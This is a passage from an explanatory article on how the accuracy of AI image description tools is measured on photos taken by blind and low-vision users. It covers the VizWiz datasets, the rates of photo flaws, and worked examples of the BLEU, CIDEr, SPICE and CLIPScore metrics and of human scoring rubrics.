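# Measuring the accuracy of AI image descriptions on photos taken by blind users

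## What image description tools do and how they are usually tested

Image description tools turn a photo into words. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use them to read mail, tell one can from another, or find out what is in a picture a friend posted. The user takes a photo with a phone, an AI system writes a description of it, and the phone reads the description aloud. Research papers often call this description a caption.

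With Be My AI, a feature of the phone app Be My Eyes, the user follows the usual sequence of pointing the rear camera at something, taking a picture and hearing a fairly long description. The user can then tap "Ask more" to write a question, or send a second picture from another angle. Be My Eyes tells users that the system will ask for another photo if the first is out of focus or off-centre. A button in the same chat calls a sighted volunteer. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind people through a lab session and ten days of daily use. Conversations had a median of three turns, and the longest had 21. People took extra turns because they needed a usable photo, wanted to clear up an ambiguous answer or were curious. The replies were more than ten times as long as their own messages.

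### The tools and the human services beside them

Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free iPhone app, in 2017 as a research project. The app has separate channels for reading aloud short text in front of the camera, scanning barcodes, capturing printed pages, and describing photos. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store* still listed the photo description channel, Scenes, as experimental. An accuracy figure for Seeing AI is ambiguous unless it specifies the channel, because looking up a barcode and describing a living room are different technical problems.

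General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can also describe photos, although their makers did not build them specifically for BLV people. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 BLV people about identifying products. ChatGPT was the most used general-purpose tool, though it was used less than Be My AI and Seeing AI.

Phone makers are also building image descriptions into their phones. Google put its Gemini model into TalkBack, the Android screen reader (software that speaks whatever is on the screen), and later extended it to answer questions, according to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*. Apple (2026) announced in May that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, would get more detailed descriptions and follow-up questions later that year. On 1 October 2026 Google began to roll out Guided Vision,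 which describes a live camera view. It can tell the user to pan right, tilt down or step back to get a better view, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*. Be My AI gave little or no such help with aiming the camera when Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied it.

Smart glasses free the user's hands and can describe a scene continuously. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, describe a blind 16-year-old from Cairo who wore Meta glasses on safari in Kenya. The app ScribeMe gave her a running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing. Running commentary is harder to test than a single description because there is no one photo to check it against. Mass-market glasses are also displacing specialist ones. Envision, which has sold AI glasses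 for blind people since 2020, plans to stop developing its products on 31 December 2026 unless it finds a partner. In Envision's *All we had, as far as we could* (2026), its founders partly attribute this to the spread of cheap consumer glasses.

People still answer many of the same questions. Be My Eyes began as a service that connects BLV callers with sighted volunteers by live video, so that a volunteer might say which bottle in a hotel bathroom is the shampoo. A speaker for the service told Hadley, an organisation that teaches people with vision loss, that it had more than 7.4 million volunteers and handled over a million calls a year. Its volunteers are untrained, while Aira, a similar service, employs trained interpreters. VizWiz, an older research system, sent a user's photo and recorded question to sighted people online, and researchers later turned its photos into test data. To match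 a human helper, an AI tool also has to be able to guide the user, for example by asking them to turn a can slightly to the left.

### From one sentence to a conversation

The early apps used captioning models, which were trained on photos paired with human-written sentences and produced a sentence for each new photo. Users couldn't ask these models questions, so someone who heard "a can on a table" could only take another picture and hope for more. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text, so the user's question can steer what the model reports. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main break with the older tools. Be My AI, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, came out on 25 September 2023. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes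 it as the first public tool of its kind made for people with visual impairments. Seeing AI changed gradually. Its Scenes channel at first gave a brief summary, then added a "more info" button for a much longer description, which Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* presents as a new feature. Users could ask questions about a photo from version 5.3, according to the App Store listing for Microsoft's *Seeing AI*.

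### What a benchmark score means

Developers mostly test these models on curated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images that researchers have selected and labelled. Each model gets one score on a benchmark. The standard example for image descriptions is MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They took their images from Flickr, a photo-sharing website popular with amateur photographers. They searched for pairs of everyday things, such as a dog and a car, because those searches turned up ordinary cluttered scenes more often than posed shots of a single object. The team labelled objects that a four-year-old could easily recognise.

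Xinlei Chen and colleagues added the captions in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write five captions for each image, which produced over a million captions for about 164,000 images. They told workers to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and avoid giving people proper names. The workers had not taken the photos and did not need any information from them.

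To score a model, researchers have it write one caption for each test image. A program then counts the words and short runs of words that the caption shares with the human-written reference captions. CIDEr, a measure that papers on MS COCO commonly report, gives more weight to wording that is rare across the whole set, so a match on "giraffe" counts for more than a match on "a man". The program averages the results over all the images.

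The score measures how closely a caption resembles ones written by people, and it cannot be converted into a percentage of correct captions. In the captioning contest that the MS COCO team ran in 2015, the best systems' captions scored higher on CIDEr than captions written by people, but human judges preferred the people's captions by a wide margin.

Such a score is still useful because it rates every model on the same images by the same rule, so developers can easily compare two models and see whether a change to one of them helped. VLMs do well on these tests. In a summary of earlier benchmark studies, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 often came close to the quality of human-written descriptions.

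### Why the score may not hold for a user's own photos

Someone using a tool to find out what is in a jar needs to know how often it is right about the photos she takes and the questions she asks. The tool's deployment accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct on what users actually send. A benchmark score is an average over one set of images, and it predicts deployment accuracy only to the extent that the test resembles actual use. The two can differ in the photos, the questions, the scoring rule and what the user does with the answer.

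Most people who post photos on Flickr can see what they are photographing and delete the failures. A BLV photographer often cannot check for blur, bad framing, rotation, an obstructing thumb or poor light. If few of the photos used to train or test a model had these image-quality flaws, the model faces a distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. Garg and colleagues measured how these flaws affect the recognition of household products in photos taken by BLV people. Their best model identified the product correctly in 98% of the photos without flaws and 75% of the photos with them.

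Those two figures show how the same model's accuracy can vary with the share of a person's photos that are flawed. If that share is *p*, the expected accuracy is 0.98 × (1 − *p*) + 0.75 × *p*. This is 86.5% for someone with flaws in half of their photos, and it approaches 75% for someone with flaws in nearly all of them. The formula is a simplification because it treats every flaw as equally harmful and covers only products.

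The MS COCO task also contains no question, whereas BLV users usually want something in particular. In a survey that Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed for the American Foundation for the Blind in *Innovation for Access*, reading text was their most common use of AI descriptions. In Apple's example, a user photographs an energy bill and asks how much it is for. "A sheet of paper on a wooden table" could be a good caption under the MS COCO instructions, but it would not tell the user how much the bill is for. The small print that the caption writers left out as unimportant may be the reason the user took the photo. A model can also be good at describing images and worse at answering questions about them. In a two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues of BLV people's everyday use of an app, the opening descriptions were highly accurate, but the answers to follow-up questions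 were much less so.

A description's score depends on the scoring rule. The caption "a can of tomato soup on a kitchen counter" shares nearly all its words with a reference caption about a can of chicken soup, so it would score well despite an error that matters to a vegetarian. Garg and colleagues object to scoring against reference texts because a caption can look reasonable while it contains a serious error or omits critical information. A person checking whether the description names the right product would mark the soup caption wrong. Evaluators who score by hand this way must also decide how to treat a tool that declines to answer, an issue that MS COCO does not raise. For example, Be My AI may respond to a dark photo by asking for a new one. Evaluators could count that reply as a failure, count it as sensible behaviour or leave it out of the total, and each choice gives a different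 percentage for the same tool.

A benchmark also gives every image the same weight, although some errors do far more harm than others in daily life. A wrong word about a holiday snapshot does little harm, but a wrong dosage could do a great deal. Be My Eyes and Apple both warn against relying on their tools where health is at stake, and Be My Eyes tells people not to use Be My AI for medicines at all. Some participants in a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked about medications and dosages nonetheless. The harm also depends on whether the user notices the mistake. The Be My AI users interviewed by Xie and colleagues checked descriptions against their memory of a room or what they could hear, and some asked a sighted person. An error caught this way wastes a minute or two. Users can't check the printed amount on a bill from memory or by ear, so the same error rate can be tolerable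 for one task and dangerous for another.

### Which models the published figures describe

Most published measurements on BLV people's own photos come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built their app on GPT-4o, released in 2024. Garg and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and two open models from 2024, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. The leading VLMs of December 2026 are newer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

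Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same photos, but for the reasons above, we can't tell how many fewer from a higher benchmark score. The error rates from 2024 and 2025 are best read as figures for the models tested. Users can also find it hard to learn which model they are using. The Be My Eyes help page *Be My AI* names OpenAI's GPT as the model behind the tool but gives no version number, so a user can't be sure which published error rate applies to the app on her phone.

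## How photos taken by blind people differ from benchmark images

Most of what researchers know about BLV people's photos comes from VizWiz, an app that sent a user's photo and spoken question to sighted people online. Its blind users took each picture to find something out. Such pictures are user-submitted photos, which people take for their own purposes and send to a description tool.

### Where the VizWiz photos came from

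*VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) introduced an app that let blind people take a picture with an iPhone, record a question and hear answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read aloud. Eleven blind people tried the app for a week and asked 82 questions. Only 55 of the 82 photos (67%) showed enough to answer the question. Seventeen were too blurry and nine too dark. The team then added a check on the phone that warned users about blur or darkness before they sent a photo.

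A free public version followed on 31 May 2011. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) counted 5,329 users and 40,748 questions in the first year. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, 41% asked what something was, 24% asked for a description (often a colour) and 17% asked for text to be read. Most of the rest had no usable question, for instance because the recording started late or stopped early.

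They also scored each photo in the sample out of five, taking off one point for each fault in focus, lighting, framing or composition. Only 18% scored five, and 7% were so dark or blurred that the researcher could not tell what they showed. Most photos had one or two faults, but a sighted person could still make out the subject.

### Three public datasets

The app had collected 72,205 questions from 11,045 users over four years. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned part of this collection into a public dataset, starting with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. Workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognise a voice. The team then removed photos that might identify someone, such as those showing faces, addressed mail, financial statements or prescriptions. They also removed 578 poor-quality photos because someone might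 recover private details by enhancing them, and 7,477 entries whose questions had fewer than two words.

The published set has 31,173 questions, each with a photo. Because of the privacy filter, it underrepresents some of the things people most need read to them, such as their post and prescriptions.

Ten workers answered each question in a few words, or replied "unsuitable image" if the photo's quality was too poor or "unanswerable" if the photo did not contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues treated a question as unanswerable when at least five of its ten answers were one of these two replies. By this rule, 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable.

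Two more datasets followed in 2020, both built on the same 39,181 VizWiz photos, about a sixth of which came without a question. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, collected five captions for each photo, 195,905 in all. They used the MS COCO task but changed the instructions to require workers to describe whatever might matter to a blind person, summarise important text and leave the photo's flaws out of the caption. Workers who could not make out the content pressed a button that filled in a standard sentence saying so. Workers also recorded whether the photo contained text.

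Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) published the labels for image-quality flaws in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*. Five workers per photo ticked any of six flaws they saw, or "none". A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

### How common the flaws are

Bad framing was the most common flaw, affecting 55.6% of the photos. 41.0% were blurry and 17.5% were rotated. Fewer were too dark (5.6%), too bright (5.3%) or obstructed, for example by a finger over the lens (3.6%).

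Chiu and colleagues also report that 51.6% of the photos had flaws, but this figure counts only photos that did not receive the label "none". Under the two-vote rule, a photo could receive both "none" and a flaw label, for example if three workers ticked "framing" and two ticked "none". Since 55.6% of the photos were labelled as badly framed, the share with at least one flaw must be 55.6% or more.

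The rarest flaws, obstructions and bad lighting, made it hardest for people to recognise what a photo showed. Workers could not recognise the content of just over 40% of the photos with either flaw. The figure was only 8.3% for rotated photos, since a viewer can turn the picture or tilt their head.

Across all photos, 14.8% were unrecognisable by the two-vote rule, but that figure depends heavily on the rule. In the captioning paper, Gurari and colleagues report how many of the five workers marked each photo as unrecognisable: none did for 68.5% of photos, one for 16.7%, two for 5.9%, three for 3.6%, four for 3.1% and all five for 2.2%. The unrecognisable share is therefore 31.5% if one vote is enough, about 9% if a majority is required and 2.2% if all five must agree. A quoted share of unusable VizWiz photos is hard to interpret without the number of votes required.

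Only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photo, according to Chiu and colleagues. In the other 70%, people could see what the photo showed, but the particular thing the user had asked about was missing, such as an expiry date printed on the other side of the carton. About 41% of the questions about unrecognisable photos were answerable, perhaps because a blurred photo can still show what colour something is.

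### What happened when benchmark models met these photos

In 2018 Gurari and colleagues tested three leading question-answering models on VizWiz. The models had been trained on VQA 2.0, a standard benchmark in which crowd workers typed questions about MS COCO images. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy on VizWiz was between 0.13 and 0.15. Human answers scored 0.75 when compared with one another in the same way.

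One reason for the models' low accuracy on VizWiz was that each model chose its answer from the 3,000 most common answers in its training data, which included only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers. After further training on VizWiz photos, the same models reached an accuracy of about 0.47.

Most of that improvement came from learning when to give no answer. With the extra training, the models trained on VQA 2.0 went from about 0.07 to about 0.78 on unanswerable questions. On the large group of open questions, such as what a product is, they rose only from about 0.15 to 0.29. Unanswerable questions account for nearly three-quarters of the gain when each type of question is weighted by how often it occurs.

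The distribution shift ran in both directions, since models trained on VizWiz scored only 0.22 to 0.32 on VQA 2.0. Captioning models had similar trouble two years later. Those trained on MS COCO had CIDEr scores of about 19 or 20 on VizWiz photos, and 48 to 61 after training on VizWiz captions.

These older models could only pick from a fixed list of answers, whereas a VLM writes its own, so their accuracy figures are of little use for judging current tools. The results still show that the photos and questions were unlike the benchmark's, which is true whichever model is used.

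### A later set of photos with different flaws

Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, collected a much smaller set of photos at Cornell Tech. Sixteen BLV people spent two weeks using an app that the researchers had modelled on the Scenes channel of Seeing AI. Of the 316 photos analysed, 92% were clear, 52% showed the whole subject with nothing in the way, and 64% were badly lit.

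| Flaw | VizWiz photos, Chiu and colleagues | Diary photos, Gonzalez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 41.0% | 8% |
| Subject not fully in view | 55.6% badly framed, 3.6% obstructed | 48% |
| Bad lighting | 5.6% too dark, 5.3% too bright | 64% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | not reported |

The figures for framing are fairly close, but those for blur and lighting are far apart. Much of the difference in lighting probably comes from how each study defined bad lighting. VizWiz workers ticked "too dark" or "too bright", while Gonzalez and colleagues also counted uneven light that threw shadows across the subject, and subjects lit from the side or behind. A clear photo of a plant on a shelf with a shadow on the wall could count as badly lit in their study and have no flaw in VizWiz.

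The drop in blur may be real, because phone cameras have improved. The early VizWiz users had the iPhones of 2010 and 2011, and several participants in the first trial blamed the camera for their bad pictures.

The photographers also differed in experience and training. All sixteen diary participants had used Seeing AI before, and the researchers trained them for an hour or more, whereas anyone could download VizWiz and start. Practice may help a little. Brady and colleagues found that the average score for photos from VizWiz's 25 heaviest users rose from 3.32 out of five for early photos to 3.62 for recent ones, although the evidence for a change over time was weak.

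The photos also differed in subject. The diary app could not read text, and its users often photographed decorations, plants, pets and buildings. They had less reason to hold the phone a few centimetres from small print, where a slight movement can blur the photo. With only sixteen participants, a few people's habits could also shift the percentages a lot.

### Differences that are not flaws

Even a sharp, well-lit photo taken by a BLV person can look quite unlike the cluttered scenes in MS COCO, because BLV people often photograph one thing from close up. In the diary study, someone who wanted a description of a Christmas tree ornament might hold the phone extremely close to it. *Salient Object Detection for Images Taken by People With Vision Impairments* (2023) introduces *VizWiz-SalientObject*, a set of 32,000 VizWiz photos in which people outlined the main object. The paper reports that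 this object fills about half of the picture on average, a larger share than in the seven other datasets compared.

The main object has text on it in 68% of the *VizWiz-SalientObject* photos, and 63% of the photos in the captioning set contain text somewhere. In the sample that Brady and colleagues sorted, food and drink was the most common subject, at 28%, and only 4% of the photos showed a room or an outdoor place. Gurari and colleagues found that only 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words in the VizWiz captions were also among the 3,000 most common in MS COCO's.

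The questions also differ. A user can usually tell by touch that she is holding a can or a shirt, and needs help with details she can't feel. One VizWiz user knew that a can was Pepsi and wanted to know if it was diet. Others asked if a powder contained sunscreen or what the oven was set to. Diary study participants often felt an object first, then took a photo to learn a missing detail, such as the colour of a shirt or the scent of a soap.

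A general description of a photo often leaves out the detail the user wanted to know. Gurari and colleagues checked whether any of the five human captions for each photo contained the answer to the user's question. An exact text match found the answer for 33% of the answerable questions. Exact matching misses answers that are worded differently, but when one of the researchers checked 100 open-ended questions by hand, the captions answered only 38%. A model that described these photos exactly as sighted workers do might therefore still not give most users the answer they wanted.

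Blind users sometimes take a photo to find out if something is absent. One diary participant photographed a chapel because she hoped to go in alone. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. Another photographed a hotel bed because he did not want to check by touch whether his roommate was asleep in it. A caption of the chapel that mentioned only the pews would meet MS COCO's standards even if someone were sitting in the back row.

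MS COCO images also stand alone, while a BLV user's photo is often one of several attempts. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 63% of respondents said they usually needed two or three photos to identify a product, and 23% needed only one. One diary participant photographed the same bedroom window from different distances to learn how far back to stand for the app to recognise it, and another photographed a telephone in the same way. People doing this already know what the object is and use the description to learn where to position the camera.

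Brady and colleagues describe a longer sequence, in which a VizWiz user wanted to know how to cook a packaged meal. Workers told the user that the box was mostly out of the frame and that the instructions were probably on another side. It took more than ten minutes to get a photo that showed the instructions. A test that scores each photo separately would record several failures and one success, but not that the user eventually got the instructions or how long it took.

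### Photos that a sighted reader cannot use either

Some photos taken by blind people do not contain the information they need. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, examined 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages. They judged 46% of the photos legible, but only 5% contained enough information to answer the user's question definitively.

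The 5% figure probably understates the quality of the photos. About half of them (134) came without a question, and the researchers noted that it was often unclear what the user wanted to know. The 46% figure is easier to interpret because it concerns only what people can read in the photo. A sighted helper with only the photo would have been unable to help with more than half of these packages.

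This failure rate is much higher than the 14.8% of all VizWiz photos with unrecognisable content, because reading a label takes more detail than recognising an object. A blurred photo can show a pill bottle but hide the name and dose. A caption worker would write "a bottle of pills on a table" and count the photo as recognisable, although it would be useless to someone who needed to know which pills they were.

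When a label is illegible, the best output is a statement that the text can't be read, ideally with advice on how to take a better photo. Any dose the system gives is a guess. It might be right, since a model may have learned the common strengths of a drug, but the user can't distinguish it from a dose read from the label. A test should therefore separate what the photo shows from what is true of the object.

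### What dropping unrecognisable photos does to a score

Researchers often leave unusable photos out of a test set because nobody can mark a description right or wrong without knowing what the photo shows. The score then measures accuracy on an easier set of photos than the one users send.

Dropping unrecognisable photos raises a tool's measured accuracy by the share of photos dropped multiplied by the gap in accuracy between recognisable and unrecognisable photos. For example, suppose 14.8% of photos are unrecognisable, and a tool is right on 80% of the recognisable photos and 10% of the unrecognisable ones. Its accuracy on all photos is 0.852 × 80% + 0.148 × 10%, or about 70%, but researchers who drop the unrecognisable photos would report 80%.

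The captioning set excludes some photos through its scoring. Gurari and colleagues left the standard "too severe" sentences out of the reference captions, so a photo that all five workers gave up on has nothing to be scored against. Photos that three or four workers gave up on stay in the test, and models scored much lower on them. One of the better models got a CIDEr score of 64.3 on photos that all five workers could caption and 44.3 on these difficult ones.

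Garg and colleagues removed more photos. They began with photos that at least three of the five workers had been able to caption, and found 1,696 flawed ones that appeared to show a single product. They dropped 566 of these because they could not identify the product with confidence, which left 1,130. Their best model's 75% accuracy on flawed photos therefore covers only those that a careful sighted person could identify. In the worst case, if the model had failed on all 566 dropped photos, its accuracy would have been 50%. It may well have got some of them right, but there was no verified product name to check its answers against.

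Dropping photos can also lower a score. The question-answering set keeps its unanswerable questions and accepts "unanswerable" as a correct reply, so a model can earn points by giving that answer. After extra training on VizWiz, one of the 2018 models scored 0.475, but it would have scored only about 0.32 without the unanswerable questions, which it handled best. Before that training, it almost never recognised an unanswerable question, and leaving them out would have raised its score from 0.13 to about 0.17.

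## How descriptions are scored and which errors the scores miss

One respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues reported that an AI tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches. The respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches, so a good scoring rule should catch this error. Only one word was wrong, and the common scoring rules give very different results for it.

### Word overlap with reference captions

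BLEU, originally developed for machine translation, counts the n-grams, or runs of *n* words, that a model's caption shares with the reference captions. For example, if the reference is "a can of Del Monte sliced pears" and the model's output is "a can of Del Monte sliced peaches", BLEU checks whether the reference contains each run of one to four words in the output.

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs also in the reference | Precision |
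|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 6/7 |
| 2 words | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 3 words | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 4 words | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

The program then combines the four precisions:

BLEU-4 = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the word counts of the reference and the output. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by writing only a few words that match the reference.

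Here the two captions are the same length, so BP is 1. The four precisions multiply to 3/7, and the fourth root of 3/7 is about 0.81. That is a high score for a caption that names the wrong fruit. Other outputs, scored against the same reference, do worse:

| Output | What is wrong with it | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| a can of Del Monte sliced peaches | wrong fruit | 0.81 |
| a can of Del Monte | does not say what is in the can | 0.67 |
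| a can of Del Monte diced pears | wrong cut | 0.64 |
| Del Monte sliced pears | nothing | 0.47 |
| a can of sliced pears | no brand | 0 |

"Del Monte sliced pears" gives the user all the information she needs, but it loses more than half its score for being short. "Diced" lowers the score more than "peaches" because it comes in the middle of the caption, where a wrong word breaks more of the longer word sequences. The last output gets zero because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference.

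In practice, researchers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before calculating BLEU, so one caption without a matching four-word run does not reduce the score to zero. They also use several reference captions per photo, so a model gets credit for matching any of them. But the extra references can contain errors. Garg and colleagues found that crowd workers' captions for VizWiz photos varied in whether they identified the product correctly. If one worker had misread the label as peaches, the model's wrong output would match that worker's caption.

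Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to reflect what most people would write about an image. It gives more weight to n-grams that are rarer in the test set's captions, then calculates how similar the weighted counts are in the output and in each reference. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the captions use "a" for all of them, "of" for 500, "can" for 100, "sliced" for 10, and "Del", "Monte", "pears" and "peaches" for five each. With the usual logarithmic weights, the single-word part of the score is about 0.75 for the peaches caption, compared with 0.86 if every word counted equally. The wrong fruit lowers the score more than it does in BLEU, but the output still gets a lot of credit for the rare words "Del" and "Monte".

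*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares the content of captions instead of counting the runs of words they share, because captions of different scenes can share a phrase. For example, two MS COCO captions, one about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field, both contain "standing on top of a". A program breaks each caption into small statements about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. *P* is the share of the output's statements that are also in the references, and *R* is the share of the references' statements that are also in the output. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

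Broken down by hand, the pears caption contains five statements: there is a can, it is Del Monte, there are pears, they are sliced, and the can holds pears. The peaches caption matches only the first two, so *P* and *R* are both 2/5 and the score is 0.4. The caption "sliced pears" contains two statements, both correct, and scores 0.57. SPICE therefore ranks the short correct caption above the longer wrong one, but it gives every statement the same weight, whether or not the user's safety depends on it.

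Anderson and colleagues compared the measures with human judgements of the systems in the 2015 MS COCO captioning contest. The share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human's correlated at 0.88 with SPICE, 0.43 with CIDEr and 0.05 with BLEU-4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Systems whose captions people found more detailed tended to get lower BLEU-4 scores (a correlation of −0.63). These figures come from SPICE's developers and cover only 15 contest entries and a set of human captions. Even so, a measure that favours less detail is a poor choice for users who often want a specific detail.

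### Comparing the caption with the photo

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did without reference captions. They used CLIP, a model that had learned from 400 million images and captions on the web to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers. The lists for a photo and a fitting caption point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar. The score is:

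CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

In practice the cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues tested the measures on errors much like the pears and peaches. They took 32,000 images, each with a true caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and checked how often each measure scored the true caption higher. With one reference caption, BLEU-4 did so 66.5% of the time, SPICE 75.5% and CIDEr 82.5%. CLIPScore reached 87.2% with no reference. With four references, CIDEr rose to 90.6%, ahead of CLIPScore.

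CLIPScore is probably much weaker at telling apart product labels than objects such as a bicycle and a motorcycle, because two cans of fruit may differ only in the text and a small picture. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is too coarse for most small print. CLIPScore also did badly on news photos, whose captions depend on names. It picked the caption that people preferred 65% of the time, while METEOR, a measure based on word overlap, did so 93% of the time. Garg and colleagues add that flaws in a photo can distort any score that uses the photo. A correct description of a blurred can might get a low CLIPScore because CLIP cannot recognize the can.

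### The VizWiz answer rule

Answers to questions are often only a word or two long, so researchers can score them more simply. *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) sets out the rule from the VQA challenge, a contest for question-answering models, which VizWiz also uses. A model's answer earns credit according to how many of the ten crowd workers gave exactly the same answer:

credit = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

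A model's answer gets one-third of full credit for each person who gave the same answer, up to full credit for three or more. Suppose a photo shows a can of pears and the question is "What's in this can?" Four people answer "pears", three "sliced pears", two "peaches" and one "fruit". A model that answers "pears" or "sliced pears" gets full credit. "Peaches" gets two-thirds, although it is wrong, and "fruit" gets one-third. "Canned pears" gets nothing because nobody gave that exact answer.

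The rule allows for differences in wording, but it gives credit for matching the ten people's answers even if they misread the label. It also suits the older models, which picked short answers from a list, better than VLMs. A full sentence such as "This is a can of sliced pears" gets no credit, so testers have to tell VLMs to answer in a few words.

Gurari and colleagues let the ten people reply "unanswerable", and three matching replies are enough for full credit, as with any other answer. If six people answer "pears" and four answer "unanswerable", a model gets full credit for either one, so the score does not show whether the model read the label.

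### Three ways of scoring by hand

Garg and colleagues scored all 7,436 captions in their study by hand. Researchers who score by hand write a rubric, a set of rules for what counts as correct, and studies of photos taken by blind and low-vision people have used quite different rubrics.

In their 2024 diary study, Gonzalez and colleagues scored each description by how well it matched what a sighted person would see in the photo. A description got 1 if it did not match at all, 2 if it partly matched and 3 if it mostly matched.

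Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also used a scale from 1 to 3, but they counted hallucinations, which are statements that nothing in the photo supports. A description with no hallucinations scored 3, one hallucination lowered the score to 2, and two or more lowered it to 1. In their example, the photo shows a plane's overhead bin with seat numbers on it. A description with the wrong seat number scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1.

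Garg and colleagues recorded the product, brand and variety shown in each photo, then marked each caption as correct or incorrect depending on whether it got these details right. They accepted small spelling mistakes and different words for the same thing, such as "chips" and "crisps". They did not accept "grilled chicken" for fried chicken, or "12-pack" for a can that holds 12 ounces. The coders could not see which model had written a caption or which flaws other people had found in the photo.

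Now take an invented description, "a can of Del Monte fruit on a kitchen counter", for a photo of a can of Del Monte sliced pears on a counter. Everything in it is true, so it gets the top score for hallucinations. A coder who compares it with a sighted person's view would probably give it a 2, since anyone who can see the can would say that it holds pears. By the strict rubric it is incorrect. Two other descriptions of the same photo show how else the rubrics can differ:

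| Description | Match with a sighted person's view | Count of hallucinations | Product, brand and variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can of Del Monte fruit on a kitchen counter | 2, perhaps 3 | 3 | incorrect |
| A can of Del Monte sliced peaches on a kitchen counter | 2, perhaps 3 | 2 | incorrect |
| A can of Del Monte sliced pears beside a blue mug (there is no mug) | 2, perhaps 3 | 2 | probably correct |

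Counting hallucinations gives the error about the fruit the same weight as describing a mug that isn't there. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so vague descriptions are the least likely to lose marks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had told their model to describe each photo in one sentence, which limited how much it could hallucinate but made omissions likely.

Garg and colleagues asked their survey respondents how often they met different kinds of errors in product captions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that left out critical information were rated the most frequent, averaging 3.82, followed by partly correct captions (3.32), inaccurate ones (3.24) and completely made-up ones (2.66). One respondent wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones, but the tool only described it as a package of meat.

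Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues scored answers to follow-up questions with a different rubric, which does account for omissions. An answer that left out part of what the user asked for, such as some of the colours of a shirt, was "partially correct". An answer that mixed true and false information was "partially incorrect". The scores for descriptions and answers therefore measure different things, and a gap between them may be partly due to the rubrics.

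### Whether coders agree

A rubric is of little use if two people apply it differently. Researchers check this by having several coders label the same items separately and calculating their inter-rater agreement, which is how far they give the same labels after a correction for chance. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

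Suppose two coders each mark 80% of captions as correct and agree on 90% of all captions. If they had assigned labels at random at the same 80% rate, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The correction matters most when nearly all the captions are correct, because even coders who hardly look at them will agree most of the time.

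Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure of agreement that works for any number of coders. Four researchers in the study by Garg and colleagues coded the same 200 captions and reached an alpha of 0.859, which is high. They then divided up the rest and discussed the ones they were unsure about.

The diary study teams relied more on discussion. Gonzalez and colleagues had two researchers separately score two participants' entries, compare their scores and then split the remaining entries. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had three researchers code two diaries together and split the rest, and one of them then reviewed every code. These steps should keep the labels fairly consistent, but they do not measure how often independent coders would have disagreed.

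Coders can also agree closely when using a rubric that misses problems that matter to users. They could all agree that "a can of Del Monte fruit" contains no hallucination, but the description wouldn't tell the user which fruit was in the can.

### When the tool gives no answer

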